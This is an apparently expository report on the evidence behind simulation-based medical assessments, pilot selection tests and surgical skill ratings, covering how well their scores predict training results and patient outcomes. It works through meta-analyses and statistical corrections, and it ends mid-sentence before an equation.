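Only 6.6% of these studies used Messick's framework, and according to Blanié and colleagues, only five of the 498 covered all five of his kinds of evidence. Most used older frameworks, including "face validity". This usually means that a test looks right to the people who take it, which Cook and Hatala compare to judging a car's speed by its colour.

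The framework a team cites is only a rough guide to the quality of its evidence. A team could study how residents go on to perform with patients without knowing Messick's framework. Another could gather all five of his types of validity evidence and still rely mainly on a comparison between experts and novices. The wrist-fracture researchers gathered some evidence of every type, but they put the most emphasis on the size of the gap between experts and novices.

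The newest review, *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* (Jaworski, Ochman and colleagues, 2026), covers a much narrower field. It examined 24 publications from 2016 onwards on simulators for this operation, which surgeons perform on infants. Nineteen had evidence about response process and 13 about content. Fewer had evidence about internal structure or relationships with other variables, and none had evidence about consequences. In 14 of the publications, the only evidence of educational benefit was subjective, such as trainees' satisfaction or confidence. Eight showed an objective improvement in knowledge or simulator performance. None of the publications showed that surgeons who had practised on a simulator operated better on a child.

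The figure for response process is much higher than the 6% that Cook and colleagues found, but the two aren't comparable, because Jaworski and colleagues counted limited and indirect evidence, while Cook and colleagues counted rater training only if researchers had shown that it worked. Many of the cleft lip simulators were also teaching tools, and their developers may never have intended to assess anyone with them. The absence of evidence about patients is harder to justify, because teaching tools are also meant to prepare surgeons to operate on patients.

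Some recent work is much better. Mohan and colleagues checked their emergency simulation against records of real patients. They postponed studying consequences until they knew more about how the scores behaved, which is sensible if they go on to do so. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* examines the link that others neglect, the effects of an assessment on the people who take it. The paper acknowledges that it used a small convenience sample. The sample also mixed learners at different levels, and pooling them may partly explain the correlation found between simulation scores and an end-of-year exam.

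Some teams do use good designs. No recent count covers all of simulation as the 2013 one did, so we don't know how much practice has changed. The evidence from surgery gives little reason to think the typical study is now very different.

### Why weak evidence persists

Researchers probably compare experts with novices mainly because it is convenient. A teaching hospital has students and senior doctors in the same building, and a researcher can test both groups in a week. Studying how residents perform with patients may take a year or more, and requires access to hospital records and a way to adjust for how ill each patient was. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers report much of their evidence because it is easy to collect.

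Expert–novice comparisons also need far fewer people than studies that correlate scores with later performance. If experts score two standard deviations higher than novices, six people in each group give researchers at least an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same probability takes about 85 people. The median study in Cook and colleagues' closer review had 32. With that number, researchers would miss a correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten, but would almost never miss a gap of two standard deviations between groups of equal size. Researchers with small samples therefore have an obvious reason to prefer expert–novice comparisons.

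Small studies are less of a problem when their results can be pooled, but Cook and Hatala found that the vast majority of validity studies concerned a newly created instrument, although researchers could usually have used or adapted an existing one. Suppose ten teams each test 32 residents and find a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If each team uses its own test, every estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.59, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. Using the same test in similar conditions would let the teams combine their results, narrowing the interval to about 0.2 to 0.4, which is precise enough for hospitals to use.

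Teams may have good reasons to build a new test, such as when a procedure is new or an old checklist leaves out the hard part. But sometimes they build one because the developers of an old test never published the item wording, scoring rules or candidate instructions needed to reuse it. Cook and Hatala list such omissions among the common mistakes in validation research.

The way researchers use the term "construct validity" has made the problem worse. Cook and colleagues found that researchers in their sample who named construct validity as their only framework nearly always meant that scores differed between levels of training, which is far narrower than Messick's meaning. A researcher who had learned the term from other simulation papers could sincerely believe that one such comparison had established construct validity.

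Cook and Hatala explain that "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence, without specifying what the evidence was, whether it was favourable, or which people and decisions it concerned. Hospital staff who read that a suturing test is "validated" may assume that high scorers suture patients well, even if the evidence shows only that surgeons score higher than students. The label can then carry over to another test. In 40 of the 217 studies, part of the evidence about content was that the researchers had based their instrument on a previously validated one. This is better than starting from nothing, but the new test can inherit the old one's gaps.

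In *How argumentation theory can inform assessment validity*, Kinnear, Schumacher and colleagues complain that so-called validity arguments in health professions education are often "merely clusters of evidence" without a framework for weighing them. Journals could ask authors to replace the word "validated" with a sentence stating what decision the test supports, for which people, and on what evidence. For many published tests, the evidence would be that experienced surgeons scored higher than students, and we don't know whether the trainees who score highest operate best.

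## How well selection tests predict pilot performance

Air forces have checked far more often than hospitals whether the people who score highest on selection tests go on to do best. They test applicants, train those they accept, and record who passes the course. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict a later result like this. *Review of Aviator Selection* (Paullin, Katz and colleagues, 2006), a survey for the US Army, reports that the army typically had five to ten applicants for each training place. Failures are expensive enough to make checking the tests worthwhile. The US Navy estimated that it lost $500,000 to $1 million on each student pilot who failed, depending on how late the student failed.

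### What applicants do

In a work-sample test, candidates perform part of the job or a close imitation of it. A test of general ability measures how well they reason with words, numbers or shapes, on the theory that people who reason well will learn to fly more easily. An air force can cheaply give a reasoning test to hundreds of applicants at once. A work sample costs more to develop and run, but depends less on a theory about which abilities flying requires.

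Apparatus tests fall somewhere between the two. They measure coordination with sticks, pedals and other controls, without requiring anyone to fly. American psychologists built many of them between the world wars, but the armed forces had largely given them up by the early 1950s because the electromechanical devices kept breaking down. Computers later made them practical again.

Martinussen, Lang-Ree and colleagues, in *Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, describe three coordination tests used by the Norwegian Air Force's selection centre. Applicants follow a target moving in one dimension in the first test, and keep correcting a marker that drifts in two dimensions in the second. The third simulates following the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to a runway. The three tests together take 40 minutes. When 51 applicants repeated the whole battery about 18 months later,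 their coordination scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.85 for the paper-and-pencil tests.

The Canadian Automated Pilot Selection System (CAPSS) resembled flying much more closely. Applicants received instruction in basic manoeuvres, such as climbs and turns, in a light-aircraft simulator and then flew them while a computer recorded their accuracy. Psychologists call this a learning sample because most applicants are beginners, so their scores partly reflect how quickly they learn a new skill. However, an applicant who has already taken flying lessons may score well without being a quick learner.

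### What the meta-analyses found

Three large meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, cover most of the evidence. Hunter and Burke (1994) used 468 correlations from 69 studies published between 1940 and 1990. Martinussen (1996) used 66 separate samples from 50 studies, 20 of them unpublished. Almamari and Traynor (2019) used 118 samples, 93 of them military, and examined the combined scores from batteries of tests. Almamari's thesis version, *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance*, reports 89 studies.

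Selection tests were nearly always judged by how well they predicted success in training. In Hunter and Burke's review, 84% of the studies recorded only whether each trainee passed or failed. All the studies Martinussen analysed used pass or fail, instructors' ratings or course grades. Almamari and Traynor included several measures of pilot performance.

The table gives the average correlations, without any statistical correction. The three reviews grouped tests differently, so the rows match only roughly.

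| Type of test | Hunter and Burke | Martinussen | Almamari and Traynor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.34 | – | 0.34 |
| Coordination and motor skill | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Mechanical ability | 0.29 | – | – |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.27 | 0.21 | – |
| Previous flying performance | – | 0.25 | – |
| Knowledge of aviation (acquired knowledge in the last column) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
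| Spatial ability | 0.19 | – | – |
| General ability or intelligence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Personality | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |

If a test's correlation with training performance is 0.34, the best guess is that an applicant at the 84th percentile on the test will reach about the 63rd percentile in training.

The two figures for work samples agree, and they come from largely different periods, since Almamari's studies date from 1987 to 2017. But Hunter and Burke's figure is based on only 2,814 people, compared with more than 52,000 for spatial ability. Hunter and Burke also didn't describe the tests they classed as job samples, and Paullin and colleagues could only guess that these included flight simulators. The figure of 0.34 is therefore not an established validity for simulator tests.

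Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Martinussen found that performance in earlier flying training correlated at 0.35 with success in learning to fly aeroplanes, but at only 0.12 with success in learning to fly helicopters. Most people who fly before they join the armed forces do so in aeroplanes, so their earlier performance is a sample of flying aeroplanes rather than helicopters. General intelligence showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.11 with success in aeroplane training and 0.27 with success in helicopter training.

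Both older reviews found lower correlations in more recent studies. Hunter and Burke suggested that this was because applicants had become more alike, fewer trainees failed, or training had changed. Almamari found no significant further decline after 1987.

Newer results are of similar size. Almamari and Traynor's 2020 meta-analysis, *Predictive Validity of the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test*, covers 32 samples of people who took the US Air Force's written test for officers. The test's pilot score correlated with training results at 0.17. Martinussen and her colleagues followed 188 students admitted to a Norwegian university's civilian flying degree over ten years. Total test scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.38 with marks in aviation theory and at −0.22 with the extra flying hours students needed, so high scorers tended to need fewer. Extra hours are a more informative criterion than pass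 or fail because they separate students who barely passed from those who found the course easy.

### Do simulators add to cheaper tests?

An air force that already gives a written test needs to know how much better it would predict with a simulator as well. Psychologists call the improvement incremental validity. It depends on how well each test predicts the criterion and on how far the two tests overlap. If they correlate with the criterion at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, the best weighted combination of their scores has a correlation *R* with the criterion, where

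*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Suppose a written test of general ability has a validity of 0.18, a simulator test has a validity of 0.34, and the two tests correlate at 0.3. Used together, they have a validity of 0.35, which is nearly double that of the written test alone but only 0.01 higher than that of the simulator test alone. If the air force used both tests to admit the top tenth of applicants, their average performance in training would be about 0.61 standard deviations above that of all applicants, compared with 0.32 if it used only the written test.

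Actual gains have been smaller, though most of the research concerns computerized apparatus tests, not flight simulators. In several US Air Force studies, adding a computer battery covering coordination, memory and attitudes to risk to the officer test explained 0 to 8 percentage points more of the variation in training results. One of these studies examined the parts separately and found that previous flying experience, which can be recorded without apparatus, raised the multiple correlation the most, by about 0.07. Coordination scores raised it by about 0.04, and information-processing scores added nothing significant.

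The same study reported that the whole battery raised the correlation by about 0.13. Paullin and colleagues equate this with about two percentage points of explained variation, but the two figures are inconsistent. A rise from 0.20 to 0.33, for example, would add nearly seven points.

Carretta and Ree (2000) judge in *Pilot Selection Methods* that simulation-based tests may add significantly to tests of cognitive ability. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown it across many air forces. Paullin and colleagues recommended that the US Army first give all applicants tests that run on an ordinary computer. Tests that need special controls would come second, and might be more useful for deciding which kind of helicopter each successful applicant should fly.

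Coyne and colleagues (2025) warn that applicants to the US Navy can practise on unofficial replicas of its computer tests, and that software makers can copy a new test within days. Tests of spatial ability and attention depend partly on being unfamiliar, so practice can raise an applicant's score without making them better at learning to fly. If some applicants practise and others don't, the test will predict performance less well than it did in the studies used to justify it.

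### The applicants nobody trained

The correlations in the table come from people whom air forces or flight schools had already accepted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If an air force takes only high scorers, its trainees differ little in their scores, so their health, effort and instructors account for more of the differences in their results. This effect, called range restriction, lowers the correlation even if the test separated strong applicants from weak ones well.

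*Skies*, an aviation magazine, reports that the Canadian air force had chosen pilots largely on their performance in the CAPSS simulator, and that decades of attrition figures showed this was not enough. Those figures were a good reason to look for additional tests, but they can't measure how well the simulator had worked, because they leave out everyone who failed the simulator test and never started training.

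Range restriction also makes it risky to rank types of test by the averages in the table. Military applicants have usually passed academic tests before they apply to fly, which narrows their range of general ability more than their range of coordination. Some of the advantage of work samples over general ability tests may therefore come from the order in which air forces test people. In Norway, spatial tests in the second stage of selection predicted training results poorly, but the applicants had already passed other spatial tests in the first stage.

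Researchers try to undo this shrinkage with a formula, and often correct for unreliable criteria as well. If two instructors would give the same student different grades, the noise in those grades lowers every correlation with them. The correction is

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(criterion reliability)

Suppose a selection test correlates with flying grades at 0.20, and the grades have a reliability of 0.60 among the trainees. Correcting for the unreliability of the grades gives a correlation of 0.20 ÷ √0.60, or 0.26. This estimates how well the test predicts a student's true standard, without the error that inconsistent grading by instructors adds. Researchers don't correct for the unreliability of the test, because the air force has to choose applicants using imperfect scores.

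For range restriction, let *u* be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the trainees' scores. Then

corrected *r* = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

If the applicants' standard deviation is 1.5 times the trainees', the estimate rises from 0.26 to 0.37. The reliability correction comes first here because the reliability of 0.60 describes the trainees, not all applicants.

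The formula assumes that each extra point on the test goes with the same improvement in grades throughout the range, and that grades vary equally widely around the prediction at every score. It also assumes the air force chose people by this test alone. Real selection usually combines several tests with medical examinations and interviews, which requires more complicated formulas.

In the example, the estimated share of variation that the test accounts for rises from 4% to 14% without data from any more trainees. The result depends heavily on *u*. If *u* were 1.1, the final estimate would be 0.28. If the air force had admitted only the top tenth on the test, *u* would be about 2.4 and the estimate would be 0.54.

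A third correction can adjust for outcomes recorded only as pass or fail. If skill follows a bell curve and half the trainees pass, even a perfect measure of skill can correlate with the result only up to about 0.80. If 90% pass, the limit is about 0.58. The pass rate also depends on policy, since an air force short of pilots in wartime will try to pass nearly everyone.

These corrections can greatly change a result. Martinussen and her colleagues cite a German study of about 400 people accepted for Lufthansa's pilot training. Together, 11 tests of ability and knowledge had a multiple correlation of 0.19 with passing. After correction for range restriction and the pass–fail criterion, the correlation was 0.55. A reader who saw only the corrected figure would not know how much of it came from the corrections.

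Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that corrections for range restriction had often been too large across the wider field of personnel selection. Meta-analysts had typically estimated range restriction from the studies that reported it, then applied that estimate to studies where the restriction was probably smaller. Many of those studies tested people whom employers had already hired by other means, so their scores may have varied almost as widely as applicants'. Sackett and colleagues conclude that selection tests remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

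Pilot researchers can heed this warning and still correct for range restriction, since air forces often do select on the tests they are studying. But researchers should calculate *u* from the actual applicants and trainees instead of borrowing it from elsewhere, and should report the uncorrected figure too.

The aviation psychologist Diane Damos argues that correcting for range restriction is inappropriate because air forces will never select pilots from an unrestricted population. This is a good objection to estimates for the general public, most of whom will never apply, but a weaker one to estimates for applicants, because the air force has to choose among them.

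### Passing the course and flying safely

Even a correct estimate of how well a test predicts training results does not show how well it predicts flying afterwards. Paullin and colleagues say that reliable measures of performance after training are extremely hard to obtain. Broach, Schroeder and Gildea (2019), in *Best Practices in Pilot Selection*, found the same reliance on training results in civilian pilot selection. They reviewed 15 test batteries for the FAA and reported that few were based on a recent analysis of what the job requires. They agreed with the International Air Transport Association, which had earlier concluded that pilot selection does not appear to have a strong scientific basis.

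Pass/fail results also give little information about why students failed. A student who can't land an aircraft and one who loses interest in flying both count as failures, though different tests might have predicted each outcome. A coordination test could therefore seem to predict performance poorly if half the failures had nothing to do with coordination.

A test's predictive validity is also harder to judge when the criterion resembles the test. Flight schools often grade part of the training in simulators, so a simulator test may predict those grades partly because some people are good with simulators.

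Suppose flying skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores on a simulator selection test, and ease with simulators, which is unrelated to flying skill, accounts for another 30%. Suppose the same is true of simulator grades at flight school. If the scores and grades have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.60. Now suppose that grades in a real aircraft also owe 30% of their variation to flying skill, but none to ease with simulators. The test will correlate with these grades at only 0.30. A researcher who had only the simulator grades could not tell that half the correlation came from ease with simulators.

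Some evidence from training is based on real flying. A US Air Force study of 3,428 male trainees found that performance in early flight tests was very strongly related to performance in later ones. It is therefore reasonable to expect a test that predicts performance in the first weeks of flying to also predict performance at the end of the course to some extent, but the finding doesn't extend to performance after the course.

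Few studies follow pilots into airline work. Martinussen and her colleagues cite German research from the 1990s in which correlations between personality scores and pilots' average check results ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 in absolute value. Check results reflect job performance more directly than course grades do, although airlines carry out many checks in simulators. Carretta and Ree found few published studies by American airlines, and suspected that the companies feared lawsuits and wanted to protect a competitive advantage.

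*A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* found that selection tests predicted initial training at 0.50 but on-the-job training at only 0.18. Pilots may be different, but this gap is a reason to be cautious about judging a selection test by early training results.

The same could happen between flight school and an airline. If a work sample correlates at 0.34 with training results, and training results correlate at 0.3 with later flying performance, the work sample will correlate with later performance at only about 0.10, unless it measures something the training results miss. Nobody has measured the correlation between training results and later performance well enough to say whether 0.3 is too high or too low.

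An air force can therefore defend its tests as a way to waste fewer training places. It has much less basis for claiming that high scorers will be safer pilots ten years later, and accident records are unlikely to show whether they are. If one pilot in a thousand has a serious accident, and accidents happen to those with the highest underlying risk, even a perfect measure of that risk would correlate with having an accident at only about 0.11. Researchers would do better to study something more common that aircraft already record, such as how often a pilot comes in to land too high or too fast.

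## Surgical skill scores and patient outcomes

Serious accidents are too rare to test whether pilots' scores predict them, but about one in five patients has a complication within a month of a colectomy (removal of part of the bowel). Researchers can therefore use hospital registries to test within a few years whether surgeons with higher skill scores have better results. They have made three different comparisons, which are easily confused with a single claim that simulator scores predict patient outcomes.

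| What researchers compare | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator scores with the same people's work on patients | People who score higher on the simulator tend to perform better with patients | Whether those patients have fewer complications |
| Ratings of a video of a real operation with the surgeon's results | Surgeons who look more skilled have fewer complications | Whether any simulator score would pick out those surgeons |
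| People who trained on a simulator with people who did not | Practice on the simulator helps | Whether the simulator's scores rank people correctly |

### From the simulator to the patient

Brydges, Hatala and colleagues (2015), in *Linking simulation-based educational assessments and patient-related outcomes*, looked for studies that had scored health professionals on a simulator and then measured the same people's work with patients. They found 33 studies with 1,203 participants. Of these studies, 24 included doctors in specialist training and eight included practising doctors.

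| What researchers measured with patients | Studies | Pooled correlation with simulator score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person performed | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long the person took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to the patients | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

For someone at the 84th percentile on the simulator, the best guess is the 69th percentile for performance with patients and the 59th for patient outcomes. Outcomes also depend on the disease, the rest of the team and luck, so one would expect their correlation with simulator scores to be weaker. But the interval for that correlation includes zero, so these five studies don't establish that simulator scores predict patient outcomes.

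The correlation of 0.51 probably overstates how well scores rank trainees at the same stage. The review's counts of studies by type of participant (students, trainees, practising doctors, dentists and nurses) add up to 41, so some of the 33 studies must have included more than one type. As with the FLS exam, mixing people at different levels can inflate a correlation.

Brydges and colleagues conclude that simulator tests with established validity evidence may replace workplace assessments for selected procedural skills. Three tests had large pooled correlations and favourable, though incomplete, evidence. The conclusion is fair for technique but hard to justify for patients' recovery.

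The relationship may also be weaker among experienced surgeons, who differ less from one another. *Computer Assisted Objective Assessment of Micro-Neurosurgical Skills From Intraoperative Videos* cites a study by Mills and colleagues in which simulator performance did not correlate with surgical skill among ten surgeons with a median of 7.25 years' experience. With only ten surgeons, though, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.63.

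### Twenty surgeons and their videos

The best-known evidence about patients comes from real operations rather than a simulator. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, studied 20 Michigan surgeons who perform laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for obesity that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. Each surgeon chose one representative video of their own operating. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 on a modified version of the OSATS scale, without knowing who was operating.

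The researchers compared these ratings with complication rates, risk-adjusted for differences between patients, from an audited registry of 10,343 patients. Surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The table gives the results for the highest- and lowest-rated quarters of surgeons, five in each. The results come from the abstract as reproduced by The Incidental Economist.

| Result | Top quarter for skill | Bottom quarter for skill |
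|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Death | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Reoperation | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Readmission | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Length of operation | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |

All 20 surgeons were fully trained, yet patients of the lowest-rated surgeons had nearly three times as many complications as patients of the highest-rated. Neither years in practice nor specialist fellowship training seemed to explain the ratings. *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes* (Birkmeyer and Reames, 2013) discusses this finding. An expert–novice comparison could have missed the differences between these surgeons, because it would have counted all 20 as experts.

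Birkmeyer told Reames that the findings could matter for certification, hiring and even deciding who should become a surgeon. The study gives some support to using ratings of real operations to judge practising surgeons, but much less to testing students or first-year residents, whose skills are still changing and who would have to be assessed on something other than a gastric bypass.

### Other operations and later outcomes

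In a 2014 letter to the journal, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, a reader objected that the result might not hold for operations with less standard technique. In *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (2023), Woods, Liberman and colleagues found seven studies that compared ratings of real operations with outcomes. The six studies that reported the number of surgeons included 151 in total.

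Six studies gave usable figures for complications. Their pooled odds ratio was 0.37 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.66), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of complications with more skilled surgeons. The results for death, readmission and infection were not statistically significant.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence than the number of studies in it, seven, would suggest. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that Birkmeyer's study carries most of the weight. They also report an odds ratio for haemorrhage of 0.66, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.68, based on two studies. Without the statistical adjustment they used, an interval that narrow would require more than 30,000 haemorrhages, but the whole review covered only 17,932 operations. The adjustment can produce such narrow intervals when two studies happen to agree. Caresyntax, a surgical software company, sponsored the work and employs two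 of the authors. A third, Jonah Stulberg, led one of the seven studies.

Stulberg and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea on colectomies. Seventeen surgeons from 11 Illinois hospitals each chose a video of a keyhole operation to remove the right side of the colon. At least ten peers and two experts rated each video. The adjusted complication rate was 15.5% for the five highest-rated surgeons and 20.6% for the four lowest-rated. Across all 17, the correlation between rating and complication rate was −0.54. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.8 to −0.1, because there were so few surgeons.

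The four lowest-rated surgeons had performed only 26 of the 1,120 colectomies in the data, while the highest-rated had performed 642. The statistical model sensibly pulled uncertain rates towards the average, but 26 operations are too few to learn much about four surgeons. Stulberg and colleagues also report that ratings predicted complications across all the operations a surgeon performed. The published figures for "all procedures" include the colectomies, which made up 63% of the top group's operations, so they don't clearly show whether skill carries over from one operation to another.

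Skill scores accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates among 17 surgeons. Those rates had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points around an average of 18%, so differences between surgeons made up only about 0.7% of the variation in whether a patient had a complication. Skill scores accounted for about a quarter of that, or 0.2% of the variation among patients. A rating can therefore be useful for predicting a surgeon's complication rate but adds almost nothing to a prediction of which patients will have complications.

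Curtis and colleagues (2020) scored the same operations whose outcomes they measured, instead of a chosen sample. They used 176 unedited videos of rectal cancer surgery by 34 surgeons in two randomized trials, whose organizers had vetted every surgeon beforehand. An assessor who did not know the surgeons' identities scored each dissection from 12 to 48. The top quarter of surgeons removed the tumour along the correct layer of tissue in 93% of cases, compared with 59% for the bottom quarter. Complications within 30 days affected 23% of the top quarter's patients, 55% of the middle half's and 50% of the bottom quarter's, so they did not fall steadily as skill rose. Recurrence and survival did not differ significantly between the groups over a median follow-up of about three years.

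*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* summarizes a study in which Mackenzie and colleagues (2015) assessed surgeons in an English training programme for keyhole bowel surgery on two videos each and used the score to separate those who passed from those who failed. Complications followed 8.7% of operations by surgeons who passed and 25% by those who failed. Comparing complication rates in this way is closer to what a certifying body needs to know than a correlation is.

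Surgeons' skill ratings are less consistently related to later outcomes. Scally and colleagues (2016) studied patients a year after gastric bypass, with surgeons' ratings again ranging from 2.6 to 4.8. Patients of surgeons rated in the top quarter had lost 67.2% of their excess weight, and patients of those in the bottom quarter had lost 68.5%. Sleep apnoea and high blood pressure had resolved about equally often in the two groups. Diabetes had resolved in 79% of patients of the lowest-rated surgeons and 73% of patients of the highest-rated.

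Brajcich, Stulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Surgical Technical Skill and Long-term Survival for Colon Cancer*, followed patients of surgeons from the Illinois programme. According to Stenger (2020), in *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer*, patients of higher-rated surgeons survived significantly longer. Skill may affect survival after cancer surgery more than it affects weight loss after a bypass. A surgeon who cuts in the wrong place during a cancer operation can leave disease behind, whereas weight loss after a bypass may depend mostly on the new anatomy and on how the patient eats. Reports of a skill score should therefore state which outcome it predicts and for which operation.

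Software ratings have begun to produce similar evidence. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* reports on a program that rated how surgeons drove the needle in prostate operations. In an analysis that counted every clip separately, patients were more likely to regain bladder control if the program had rated the clip as skilled (odds ratio 1.31, interval 1.08 to 1.58). Combining the clips from each operation raised the odds ratio to 1.89 but widened the interval to 0.95 to 3.76, which includes 1, or no effect. The second analysis is more trustworthy because clips from the same operation share one patient and one outcome, so they are not independent evidence.

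### Does better technique cause the better outcomes?

A hospital hiring a surgeon should care why the highest-rated surgeons have fewer complications, though a patient choosing one may not. If the ratings partly reflect a good team or healthier patients, a highly rated surgeon may not have the same advantage in a new job.

Practice is one possible explanation for the link between skill scores and patient outcomes. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that lower-rated surgeons performed about 53 bypasses a year and higher-rated surgeons about 157. If frequent operating improves technique, and better technique prevents complications, then practice partly explains the better outcomes. But a busy surgeon's nurses and anaesthetists also get more practice, and they might prevent complications even if the surgeon's technique were ordinary.

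Hospitals also differ in safety culture. In a study of 22 Michigan hospitals, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery*, those with a stronger safety culture had fewer serious complications. These complications tended to be most common where nurses thought teamwork was poor. Norton, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes*, point to surgeons' own leadership and communication, which a video of instruments inside the abdomen would mostly not capture.

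One result in the meta-analysis is consistent with this worry. The odds ratio for medical complications, such as pneumonia and kidney failure, was 0.23, a much stronger association than the 0.66 for haemorrhage. Poor technique should increase the risk of bleeding at least as much as the risk of pneumonia. Longer operations might explain some of the medical complications, but so might worse care on the ward.

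Letting surgeons choose their own videos could bias the results in either direction. If all surgeons sent their best performance, the ratings would measure what they can do rather than what they usually do, and would probably understate the differences between them. But surgeons who operate more have more videos to choose from, which could make them look more skilled than they are. If two equally good surgeons each sent the best of a year's work, the best of 157 operations would on average score higher than the best of 53 by about 0.4 standard deviations of their case-to-case variation. The researchers asked for representative videos, which should limit this bias, but they couldn't check whether the videos were representative.

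Another problem is that the surgeons were volunteers. Birkmeyer told Reames that persuading surgeons to participate was the hardest part of the study, and was possible only because his group had worked with them for years. Surgeons who expected low ratings may have declined. Their absence could weaken the correlation through range restriction, as in pilot selection.

There are good replies to several of these objections. Risk adjustment removes the differences between patients that the registry records. In Curtis's study, differences in the cancers would if anything have hidden the benefit of skill, because 63% of the top quarter's patients had needed treatment before surgery, compared with 35% of the bottom quarter's, and their tumours were lower and harder to reach. (They were also slightly younger and slimmer, which would help.)

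*Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* also compared the Michigan surgeons' bypass ratings with their complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes part of the stomach without rerouting the gut. The rates were almost identical, at 5.7% for surgeons in the top quarter and 5.5% for those in the bottom quarter. This weakens the case for using one video to judge a surgeon's whole practice. But it supports the causal reading of the bypass result, since a better hospital or healthier patients should have reduced complications after both operations. The support is limited, because good hospital care, like surgical skill, might matter less when the operation is easier.

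Scally's null result also counts against the explanation that the top surgeons simply attracted more motivated patients, since those patients should have lost more weight. Stulberg and colleagues planned a similar check by separating complications that poor technique could plausibly cause from those it probably couldn't. Ratings correlated at −0.51 with the first group and −0.20 with the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but 17 surgeons are too few to show that it is real.

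Averaging scores from ten or more raters answers the complaint that the scores are subjective, because it evens out disagreement between raters. Evening out a surgeon's good and bad days would take more videos of each surgeon. Using a single video probably makes the relationship between skill and outcomes look weaker than it is. If ratings of two videos of the same surgeon correlated at 0.5, Stulberg's correlation of −0.54 would imply a correlation of about −0.76 between outcomes and the surgeon's average rating over many videos.

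Scoring the patient's own operation, as Curtis did, creates a different problem because scarring or a narrow pelvis can make a good surgeon look awkward and also cause complications. Median scores in Curtis's study fell from 43 in the easiest cases to 36 in the hardest. *Technical Performance as a Predictor of Clinical Outcomes in Laparoscopic Gastric Cancer* used the same approach with 61 patients and found that low scores were associated with 6.5 times the odds of a major complication. Only three surgeons performed those operations, so the study mostly compares operations rather than surgeons. The Michigan and Illinois studies avoided the problem of anatomy by scoring a separate video, since one patient's difficult anatomy can't explain another patient's complication.

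Statistical adjustment cannot make up for the small number of surgeons or the rarity of deaths. The Michigan registry had 10,343 patients but only 20 skill ratings, and the main comparison was between two groups of five surgeons. At the complication rates in that study, about 160 operations per surgeon would be enough to tell a top surgeon from a bottom one four times in five. Using deaths instead would take about 5,500 operations per surgeon, or 35 years at 157 operations a year. A link between skill and mortality is plausible, but no hospital could use deaths to check an individual surgeon's rating.

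The evidence makes it likely that technique causes part of the difference in complications, at least in demanding operations, but how large a part is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by coaching a randomly chosen half of a group of surgeons and seeing whether their ratings rise and their complications fall. Birkmeyer told Reames in 2013 that two colleagues were studying whether large-scale coaching was feasible.

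### What a benefit from training shows

Studies of simulator training have an advantage over the video studies because researchers can assign people to train or not. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, argue that under the right conditions the results of training carry over to better care and health. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* more cautiously notes that studies of deaths and major complications tend to be small, short and confined to one site.

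Gynecological surgery is a typical case. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* pooled the available studies and found that simulator training raised skill scores by 0.85 standard deviations and shortened operations by 0.62 standard deviations. Only three studies, with 156 people in total, reported complications. The odds ratio for complications was 0.78, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.45, so training might more than halve the odds or raise them by almost half.

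Evidence that simulator practice improves surgery does not validate the simulator's scores. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 20 residents to practise gallbladder removal on a simulator and 20 to ordinary teaching. The simulator group then averages three errors per operation on patients, and the other group averages seven. The trial would be strong evidence that the practice worked. But if the residents benefited from rehearsing the order of the steps and the simulator's scores measure only speed, the fastest residents on the simulator might make as many errors with patients as the slowest.

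Successful training can also leave a score unable to predict outcomes, because residents who all practise to the same standard finish with nearly the same score. Conversely, a test of depth perception might predict who will operate well, even though practising the test would not make anyone a better surgeon.

### Joining the simulator to the patient

A certifying body might still hope to build its case from two of these literatures. Simulator scores correlate at 0.51 with performance on patients, and in Illinois video ratings correlated at 0.54 with avoiding complications. If the simulator score says nothing about complications beyond what the video rating already captures, the correlation between simulator score and avoiding complications is the product of the two:

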